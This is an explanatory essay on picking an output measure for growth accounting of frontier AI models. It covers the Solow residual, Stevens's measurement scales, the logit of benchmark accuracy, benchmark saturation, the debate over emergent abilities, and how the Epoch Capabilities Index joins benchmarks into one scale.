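# Choosing an output measure for growth accounting of frontier AI

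## What growth accounting needs from a measure of AI capability

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output into a part that comes from using more inputs and a remainder, the productivity residual, which reflects getting more from the same inputs. The economist Robert Solow laid out the method in 1957, and statistical agencies still apply it to countries and industries. Researchers now apply it to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, to learn how much of the progress from one generation to the next came from bigger training runs and larger research staffs, and how much came from better methods.

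Growth accounting for AI requires an output index, a number for how capable each model is. For a national economy, the obvious index is real output. AI has at least seven candidates, which grow at different rates, and for some of them a growth rate has no clear meaning. The size of the residual therefore depends on which one the accountant picks.

### Solow's residual

Solow wrote an economy's output as Q = A · K^α · L^β, where K is the stock of capital, L is employment and A is a multiplier that raises the yield of both inputs together. Taking logarithms and looking at the change over a year gives the growth-accounting identity:

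growth of Q = α × growth of K + β × growth of L + growth of A

A growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm per year, which is approximately the percentage change when changes are small. The exponents α and β are elasticities. Each gives the percentage change in output when its input rises by one percent and the other input stays fixed. The growth of A is the residual. The encyclopedia entry *Solow Residual, The* describes A, usually called total factor productivity, as the efficiency with which an economy uses its capital and labour.

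Suppose a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year, its capital stock by 4 percent and its hours of work by 1 percent. If the elasticities are 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. Together they account for 1.9 points, and the remaining 1.1 points are the residual.

The elasticities in growth accounting usually come from income shares. According to *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of university lecture notes, this shortcut assumes that employers pay each input its marginal product (what one more unit of it adds to output) and that doubling both inputs doubles output. If both assumptions hold and wages make up 70 percent of income, labour's elasticity is 0.7. In *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”*, Solow (2001) wrote that the shortcut had made him uncomfortable from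 the start.

Nobody observes A directly, so every error elsewhere in the equation ends up in it. Solow described the work of his successors as "whittling away at the residual", either by crediting part of it to some measurable input, such as workers' skills, or by correcting the measured output. A correction to output growth changes the residual by the same amount. If the statisticians in the example decide that they overlooked improvements in the goods and that output grew by 4 percent, the residual rises from 1.1 to 2.1 points, even though production itself has not changed.

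Ordinary output at least has units. A steelworks can weigh its product, and switching from tonnes to kilograms multiplies every figure by a thousand without changing the growth rate. To add steel to haircuts in a national total, statisticians value both in constant-price dollars, using the prices of a fixed year. Market prices make this possible, but the result is less reliable than a weight. Solow imagined one economy in which identical machines get cheaper to build and another in which machines cost the same but get better, and pointed out that nobody could distinguish the two using aggregates and price indexes.

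Capability has no unit that can be added up. Two copies of a model can do twice as much of the same work, but together they are not a model that is twice as capable, and capability is not sold in measured quantities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids the problem by defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. It treats efficiency as a separate variable, which does have a unit: the research input supplied per unit of computing power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that much recent theory tracks efficiency because it has a unit, and therefore does not model growth in intelligence itself.

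### The same identity for frontier models

Carrying the identity over to AI means putting capability, C, where national output stood:

growth of C = ε_T × growth of T + ε_L × growth of L + residual

Here T is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model; L is research labour; and ε_T and ε_L are the elasticities of capability with respect to T and L. AI research also uses compute for other purposes, mainly experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour and therefore a bottleneck. A fuller account would list it separately.

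The inputs are comparatively easy to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. It also notes that total staff is not the same as research staff, and that estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024. These problems make the number of people or operations uncertain, but the ratio between two counts still has a clear meaning, since two hundred researchers are twice as many as one hundred.

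The residual should capture progress that did not come from more of the measured inputs. *AI software progress*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists improvements to algorithms, data quality and training techniques. This is usually called algorithmic progress, a term that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a bit of a misnomer because better data count too.

How much of this ends up in the residual depends on how the account treats research labour. In Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model, researchers and existing AI systems affect capability indirectly, by raising algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Efficiency and training compute together determine capability. An account with compute as its only input leaves the whole contribution of algorithmic efficiency in the residual. If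 research labour is added as a second input, the residual contains only the part that extra researchers do not explain. Two studies of the same models can therefore correctly report different residuals if they treat research labour differently.

Growth accountants also have to choose how to express progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, considers both the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. The first is a ratio of FLOP to FLOP, while the second is measured in points on whichever index is used. In an example of the compute-side approach from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the text-prediction performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

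At least one study has carried out the full growth accounting exercise with an output in ordinary units. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to complete, some without AI and the rest with one of thirteen language models assigned at random. The output was the time a task took in minutes, so a percentage change in it is meaningful. Each year of model progress cut that time by about 8.3 percent. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a cut of about 6 percent, and training compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, so compute accounted for 4.8 points. Merali called the remaining 3.5 points "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". This split is uncertain because the compute effect is statistically weak (p ≈ 0.31). Newer models also tended to be larger, so a regression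 on compute alone can attribute gains from better methods to compute.

The same experiment shows that measured growth depends on the choice of output. Expert graders also marked the work out of seven. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute. When people used the models, the grades stayed near 4.3 whichever model they had, so an accountant who had chosen those grades as the output would have found no growth to explain.

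Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, use a different output measure. They estimate total US AI production, adjusted for quality using the falling price of a fixed level of performance and the pace of algorithmic progress. Raw compute capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly tripling each year, while quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year, or about 21-fold. If output rises in proportion to raw compute, a factor of about seven a year remains unexplained. In logarithms, this residual is 1.9, more than fifty times the 0.035 in Merali's account. The studies also differ in their inputs and elasticities, but most of the gap comes from what they count as output. Merali counts minutes of human work, while Korinek and McKelvey count the volume of machine work in constant-quality units.

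### Which statements need which scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended without agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement takes several forms, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

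On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only order carries meaning. Any monotone transformation, which keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps, therefore loses no information. On an interval scale, differences also carry meaning, so only the unit and the zero point can be changed without losing information. On a ratio scale, zero is not arbitrary and ratios carry meaning too, so only the unit can be changed.

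The ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, take a day with a high of 110 degrees Fahrenheit after a day with a high of 100. The ratio is 1.10, an apparent rise of 10 percent. In Celsius the highs are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the rise is just under 2 percent. Ratios of temperature differences stay the same across these scales. Highs of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit differ by 19 and 20 degrees, a ratio of 0.95, which is the same in Celsius. Suppes and Zinnes therefore call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every relabelling that the scale allows.

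*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's classification of measurement scales to AI. The table pairs Perrier's examples with the kind of claim each scale can support.

| Scale | Harmless relabellings | A claim it supports | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any monotone transformation | Model A ranks above model B | A place on a leaderboard |
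| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | This year's gain was twice last year's | A hypothetical capability score from item response theory |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | The quantity grew by 40 percent | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The zero point of the resulting score is arbitrary.

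The growth-accounting identity belongs in the bottom row, with ratio scales, because it starts by taking logarithms of output, and Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note that reproduces a later version of the classification, lists percentage variation only for ratio scales and classifies raw test scores as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals. Most scores for frontier AI's output are not on a ratio scale, although its inputs are.

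Growth accounting can still use an interval scale. Some scores are logarithms of a ratio-scale quantity, as decibels are, so the difference between two scores is a growth rate of that quantity. Researchers can also state a result per point of the index. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. This claim doesn't depend on where the index places zero, but it does assume that a point is the same size everywhere on the index.

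A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually by the fraction solved. Even ranking systems by their scores assumes a single scale of capability, which Perrier warns may not exist, because one system can beat another on some tasks and lose on others. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 166, but Epoch AI noted that it led on mathematics benchmarks and not on software engineering. Whether it was the most capable model depends on how much weight mathematics gets. Ord points out that people who agreed on the weights, and therefore on the ranking, would still have no agreed way to assign numbers to it. Progress can be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another.

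Arithmetic on test scores can still be useful. Stevens thought that banning averages of ordinal data would probably serve no good purpose, since they often lead to fruitful results. He thought they mislead only to the extent that the gaps between successive ranks are unequal. Suppes and Zinnes add that a scale can come close to being an interval scale. If an investigator can rank both some twenty objects and the gaps between them, and no gap is wildly out of proportion, the rankings nearly determine the numbers once a zero point and unit are chosen. For AI, the hard part is finding evidence for ranking the gaps.

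### The candidates

Seven measures, or families of measures, are in use or on offer as the output index:

- Benchmark accuracy is the share p of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves, and its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), spreads that share over a scale without a floor or ceiling.
- Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, infer one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks.
- Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text during the first and largest stage of training.
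- Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert the results of head-to-head contests between models into points.
- Task-horizon length is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, already treat it as the product of training compute and algorithms.
- Compute-equivalent units express an improvement as the factor by which training compute would have had to rise to achieve the same thing.
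- Quality-adjusted prices track what it costs to buy a fixed level of performance, and so turn spending on AI into a volume of output, much as constant-price dollars do for an economy.

Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness provides a test for any measure of AI capability. The test is to apply a monotone transformation to the scores, leave the models and their inputs unchanged, and recalculate the residual. If the residual changes, the original figure depended partly on the choice of scale, and it is justified only if something outside the scores, such as hours, dollars or FLOP, gives a reason to prefer that scale.

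## Benchmark accuracy and its logit

Benchmark accuracy, p, is the easiest output index to obtain, because developers publish scores with most new models. Accuracy is bounded between 0 and 100 percent, so the gains from a line of models that keeps improving must eventually shrink, however fast the underlying capability grows. If inputs grow steadily over the same period, the slowdown appears in the productivity residual.

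### One line of models, three residuals

Suppose a developer releases a better model every year and tests each one on the same benchmark. If the logit of the score rises by 1 a year, from −2 to 3, the yearly accuracies are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent.

An accountant could measure output as accuracy, p, or as the number of tasks attempted per error, 1/(1−p), which rises from 1.1 for the first model to 21 for the last. The growth rate of tasks per error equals the yearly fall in the logarithm of the error rate. A third option is the odds, p/(1−p), the number of correct answers per error, which rises from 0.14 to 20. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so its yearly change is already the growth rate of the odds, and taking the logarithm again would be a mistake. These measures are all monotone transformations of one another.

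Suppose training compute grows sixfold every year and accounts for half of average growth on the chosen scale. With a constant elasticity, compute then contributes the same amount every year, and the residual is the rest of that year's growth.

| Change in score | Growth of accuracy | Residual | Growth of tasks per error | Residual | Growth of odds | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 27 percent | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
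| 27 to 50 percent | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 to 73 percent | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 73 to 88 percent | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 88 to 95 percent | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The models and compute are the same in every column, but the measured progress of the developer's methods differs. Accuracy shows the methods improving quickly at first and eventually getting worse. Tasks per error shows them getting worse at first, then improving faster every year. The odds show steady improvement.

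This happens because the accountant holds constant an elasticity that changes with the score. Suppose the odds respond to compute with a constant elasticity ε. When the logit rises by a small amount, ln p rises by (1−p) times that amount, and the logarithm of tasks per error rises by p times that amount. The elasticity of accuracy is therefore ε(1−p), which falls toward zero as the score nears 100 percent, while the elasticity of tasks per error is εp, which rises toward ε. Sixfold growth in compute is 1.79 in logarithms, so a contribution of 0.5 a year implies that ε is 0.28. The elasticity of accuracy then falls from 0.25 at a score of 12 percent to 0.013 at 95 percent, but the accountant in the table used 0.12 throughout. As a result, the estimated contribution of compute is too small at the start and too large at the end, and the residual is too large at the start and too small at the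 end. Dividing each year's growth by the elasticity at that score would remove this error, which is the idea behind compute-equivalent units.

This does not prove that the odds are the right index, because the calculation assumed from the start that the odds have a constant elasticity. An accountant who assumed this of accuracy instead would conclude that the accuracy column was correct and the odds column distorted. Six scores and a record of compute are not enough to determine which assumption is right, because nobody observes the residual separately.

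The table also fixes compute's share of growth at half on every scale, which makes the scales look more alike than they may be in practice. Suppose instead that the accountant measures the elasticity in the first year, when compute explains half of the growth, and applies the same elasticity to later years. Over the five years, compute then explains 98 percent of the growth in accuracy, 50 percent of the growth in the odds and 16 percent of the growth in tasks per error. The share left for better methods therefore ranges from 2 to 84 percent, depending on the scale.

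### What the logit rests on

The logit of accuracy is unbounded, so progress measured on it can stay steady indefinitely. That is convenient, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the logit are equal steps in capability. Showing this requires a reason to think that accuracy is a logistic function of capability.

The usual argument for taking the logit of accuracy assumes a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass/fail benchmark as reporting the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds some cut-off. Applied to a whole test, the idea is that each task has a difficulty and a model solves the tasks whose difficulty is below its capability, so accuracy is the share of such tasks. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, accuracy follows an S-shaped logistic curve as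 capability rises, and its logit recovers capability up to an arbitrary unit and zero point.

The spacing of the logit scale depends on how the benchmark's designers distribute task difficulty. If they add tasks slightly too hard for today's best model, the next improvement will look larger. Few designers aim for a logistic distribution of difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the logistic curve as the link function of its latent-capability model, and notes that with only one benchmark the estimated capability is essentially the logit of the score. It justifies the curve on the grounds that accuracy should rise roughly in a straight line with capability until the test becomes too easy, and the logistic curve is a smooth version of that. The paper also tests a straight line clipped at 0 and 100 percent. In cross-validation, which checks a curve against scores left out of the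 fitting, the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation and the clipped line 86.8 percent.

That near tie is a problem for growth accounting because the two curves imply different patterns of growth. On the clipped line, capability rises in proportion to percentage points. The six-model example gains 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so progress speeds up and then slows to less than half its initial pace. On the logit, the same models improve at a constant pace. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle of the range, so most of the difference comes from the ends.

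The probit is a closer alternative to the logit. It uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, which is some reason to prefer it if task difficulty is the sum of many small independent factors. On the probit, the yearly gains in the example are 0.56, 0.62, 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. If compute is again credited with half of average growth, the residual falls from 0.28 in the first year to 0.21 in the last, a mild slowdown. The choice between the two matters little for accuracies between about 20 and 80 percent, but it matters more near the ceiling. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent is 2.3 times as large as a rise from 50 to 73 percent on the logit, but only 1.2 times as large on the probit.

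Evidence from outside the test could favour one curve over another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the logit of accuracy on single benchmarks with the logarithm of each model's time horizon, measured in human working time. A straight-line fit using the logit of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75 percent of the variation in held-out models. The median across 18 benchmarks was 62 percent, and for the coding test SWE-Bench Verified the line did worse than guessing the average. The logit of a well-chosen test can therefore track a quantity with real units fairly well, but the logit of another test may not.

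### Floors, ceilings and faulty questions

Random guessing scores about 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test. The standard correction assumes that a model guesses at random on any question it can't answer, and rescales the score to (p − 0.25)/0.75 before taking the logit. The correction has a large effect on scores near 25 percent. Progress from 27 to 50 percent raises the uncorrected logit by 1 and the corrected one by nearly 3. A model that scores 24 percent through unlucky guessing has a negative corrected score, so its logit is undefined.

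Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark can even fall below chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took small language models, reset their final layers and trained them again on news text mixed with questions in the style of MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects. When these questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most of the models scored near 0 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they never gave an answer in the required format. For those models, a rise from 0 to 25 percent would have measured how well they followed the format rather than what they knew.

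Mislabelled questions create the opposite problem. If the answer key is wrong on 3 percent of questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 97 percent, so the logit should be measured against that ceiling, as ln(p/(0.97−p)). A score of 95 percent has a logit of 2.9 if the ceiling is 100 percent and 3.9 if it is 97. In the six-model example, lowering the ceiling to 97 raises the last year's gain from 1 to 1.7 and barely changes the first year's. The residual then climbs from 0.41 to 1.11 instead of staying flat. An accountant who didn't know about the faulty questions would miss this acceleration, and overestimating their number would produce acceleration that didn't happen.

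Such faults are common, but their extent is usually unknown. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40. These problems include leaked test questions, ambiguous wording and unbalanced content as well as wrong answer keys, so the count can't be used to set an accuracy ceiling for any particular test. Faults also occur outside multiple-choice tests. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that the automatic checks for many often-failed tasks in SWE-Bench Verified reject working solutions.

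The top scores on GPQA Diamond are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark has little left to measure. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1 with 95.45 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20 and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, another tester's description of its methods, lists it among legacy evaluations. The gap of 0.75 percentage points between first and third place is 0.16 on the logit scale if the ceiling is 100 percent and 0.40 if it is 97, so an unverified guess about the answer key more than doubles the logit gap.

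The gap may also be noise. Akhtar and colleagues start from the usual formula for the standard error of a score, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For scores near 95 percent on 200 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points for each model and 2.2 points for the difference between two models. The logit stretches the top of the scale, which also magnifies the noise there. On the same 200 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.14 at a score of 50 percent, 0.32 at 95 percent and 0.71 at 99 percent. At 99 percent, a year's gain in the six-model example would be hard to distinguish from chance.

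Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. They compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each benchmark with the expected noise, and rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as expected from the formula. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four benchmarks kept theirs private.

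A change in scoring rule can affect a model's score more than years of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons, and Vals AI let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this gave a score of 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, while counting the refusals as failures gave 55.56 percent. The difference on the logit scale is 2.4, or more than two years of growth in the example. Either rule is defensible for some purpose, but switching between them halfway through a series would produce a large residual caused only by the change in scoring.

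At a score of exactly 0 or 100 percent, the logit is infinite. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The first two scores have logits of 3.9 and 6.9, but the third has no finite logit. Statisticians often avoid this problem by adding 0.5 to both the number of correct answers and the number of errors. A perfect result on 50 questions then has a logit of 4.6, while a perfect result on 500 has a logit of 6.9. These two logits reflect the size of the test and put only a loose lower bound on the model's capability.

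Averaging creates a subtler difficulty. Item response theory applies the logistic curve to individual questions, but an accountant usually has only an overall score, and the logit of an average is generally not the average of the logits. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of success on each question in the easy half of a test (a logit of 3) and a 5 percent chance on each question in the hard half (a logit of −3), so its overall score is 50 percent. If the model then improves by 1 logit a year on every question, the logit of its overall score rises by 0.20 in the first year, then by 0.33, 0.55 and 0.77. The early increases are small because a 1-logit gain adds few percentage points when the chance of success is close to 0 or 100 percent. An accountant working from the overall score would report that productivity growth had accelerated, even though the model improved at a constant rate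 on every question.

Scores on individual questions would fix this, but they aren't published for many benchmarks, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used average scores. It fitted a separate slope for each benchmark because some have a wider range of question difficulty than others. Changing the slope stretches or squeezes the logistic curve, but it can't reproduce the plateau that appears in the middle when half of a test's questions are much harder than the other half.

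### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Before anyone applied growth accounting to AI, researchers had argued at length about a closely related effect, in which larger language models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called these emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in small models, present in large ones, and not predictable from the trend among the small ones. They listed 137. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as a striking example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

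Whether that is a sudden jump depends on the scale. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first and second models and by 19 points per doubling between the second and third, so returns to size roughly tripled. The logit of the same scores rose by 1.9 per doubling at first and 1.0 later, so on that scale returns nearly halved.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in accuracy came from the metric. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose a task needs a string of L correct tokens, and the probability of getting each one right improves smoothly with model size. If errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is the single-token probability raised to the power L. With five tokens, single-token probabilities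 of 50, 70 and 90 percent produce accuracies of about 3, 17 and 59 percent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but when they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, the smaller models also scored above chance, where earlier results had shown zero accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

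Their model also implies an alternative to the logit. It assumes that the error per token falls as a power of model size, so −ln(−ln p), which statisticians call the log-log link, rises linearly with the logarithm of size. An accountant who believes that a test gives credit only for an unbroken chain of correct steps should use this link instead of the logit. Progress in the six-model example then accelerates, with yearly gains of 0.48, 0.64, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.96, and the residual rises from 0.10 to 0.58. The probit gave a mild slowdown for the same scores.

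Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make the same point with a larger sum. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token may need correcting, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that some of the curves look smooth because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10 to nearly 100 percent doesn't stand out. These replies concern what is worth measuring and don't affect the arithmetic of the 2023 argument.

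Other replies challenge its scope by pointing to jumps that persist under continuous metrics. Wei cited one in transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where the loss itself has a sharp kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval throughout training, and found abrupt improvement on three metrics, two of them continuous, once the models' text-prediction error fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. In contrast, Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using two leaderboard datasets of 1,186 and 4,569 models.

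A smoother metric isn't always enough, as some of the original critics showed in a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They traced multiple-choice scores back through the steps that produce them. A model first assigns a probability to the correct answer among everything it could write. On the science exam ARC Challenge, this raw probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. When it was divided by the total probability of the listed options, as multiple-choice grading does, only about 40 percent of questions still correlated that strongly. Grading answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The probability assigned to the wrong options fluctuates as models grow. The Brier score, a continuous metric that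 had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 paper, barely helped.

Taking the logit of accuracy rescales the scores but cannot recover information lost in grading. Counting wrong tokens or reading off probabilities extracts more information from the model's outputs, and may rank models differently. For example, a model that improves over a year from hopeless to nearly right on every question scores 0 percent throughout, and the logit of 0 is undefined. That year's progress will appear in the accounts only later, when a successor first gets full answers right.

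Zhao and colleagues' explanation makes both camps partly right. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying only the model's size and random seed (the arbitrary starting point of a training run), and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At intermediate sizes the results fell into two clusters: some runs learned the general method and others failed. The probability of success rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success, so anyone who trained a single model at each size would probably have seen a jump. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, both in this experiment and in their MMLU experiment. If frontier models behave in the same way, part of the residual in any one year comes from chance variation between training runs, and changing the measurement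 scale will not remove it.

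## Indices that combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between frontier models for a few years at most, so growth accounting over a longer period has to link several benchmarks. Item response theory offers a way to do this, since it lets testers compare students who sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the theory to AI models, treating each benchmark as a single exam question.

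The index has no ceiling, so it avoids the main defect of accuracy as an output index. But its zero and unit are arbitrary, so its percentage growth is meaningless. The spacing of its points also depends on the assumed shape of a curve.

### How the index joins tests together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

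A benchmark has a steeper slope when its questions are similar in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability, while one with mixed questions covers a wide range with less precision at each level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal overall difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

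Suppose three models take two tests that both have a slope of 1. The weakest model takes only the easy test and scores 50 percent, a logit of 0. The strongest takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, a logit of 1. The middle model takes both, scoring 88 percent on the easy test (a logit of 2) and 27 percent on the hard one (a logit of −1). Its logits differ by 3, so the hard test is 3 units harder than the easy one. The strongest model is therefore 4 units above the weakest, although they never took the same test.

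This result depends on the slopes. If the hard test has a slope of 2, the same scores put the strongest model only 3 units above the weakest. The middle model's results can't show which slope is right, but adding a second model that took both tests could. If it beat the middle model by one logit on each test, for example, the slopes would have to be equal. The method therefore needs many models with results on the same benchmarks, and the paper drops any model with results on three or fewer.

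The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. From these it estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, which makes 253 numbers after excluding two that have to be set by hand. A least-squares routine starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

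The scores can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so both have to be set by hand. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten while dividing every slope by ten leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The paper sets both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It calls the scale arbitrary and says it may revisit these two anchors.

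The published index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and no longer uses least squares. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a method that gives each capability, difficulty and slope a range of plausible values. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. Epoch AI reports the mean of each model's range with a 90 percent interval. The two anchor models have no interval because the rescaling fixes their scores at 130 and 150.

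The new method assumes that scores scatter around their expected values according to a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore lowers perfect scores to 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the results depend on this choice, because the formula for the beta distribution uses the logarithms of the score and of the error rate. A perfect score lowered to 99.9 percent has a logit of 6.9, while one lowered to 99 percent has a logit of 4.6. Under least squares, the choice would hardly matter, because it would change the score by less than one percentage point. Perfect scores therefore cause the same problem here as they do for the logit of a single benchmark, though the other benchmarks in the index reduce its effect.

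### Points and percentages

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the published index rises 20 points, or 15 percent. On the paper's scale, the score rises from 1.81 to 2.65, or 46 percent. Starting from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.97, the increase is 35 percent. If the paper had set zero at GPT-4's capability, the 46 percent increase would have been a fivefold increase.

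The table compares the paper's values, converted to the published anchors, with the values Epoch AI listed on September 1, 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | Paper's scale | Converted to the published anchors | Published index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
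| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150.0 | 150.0 |

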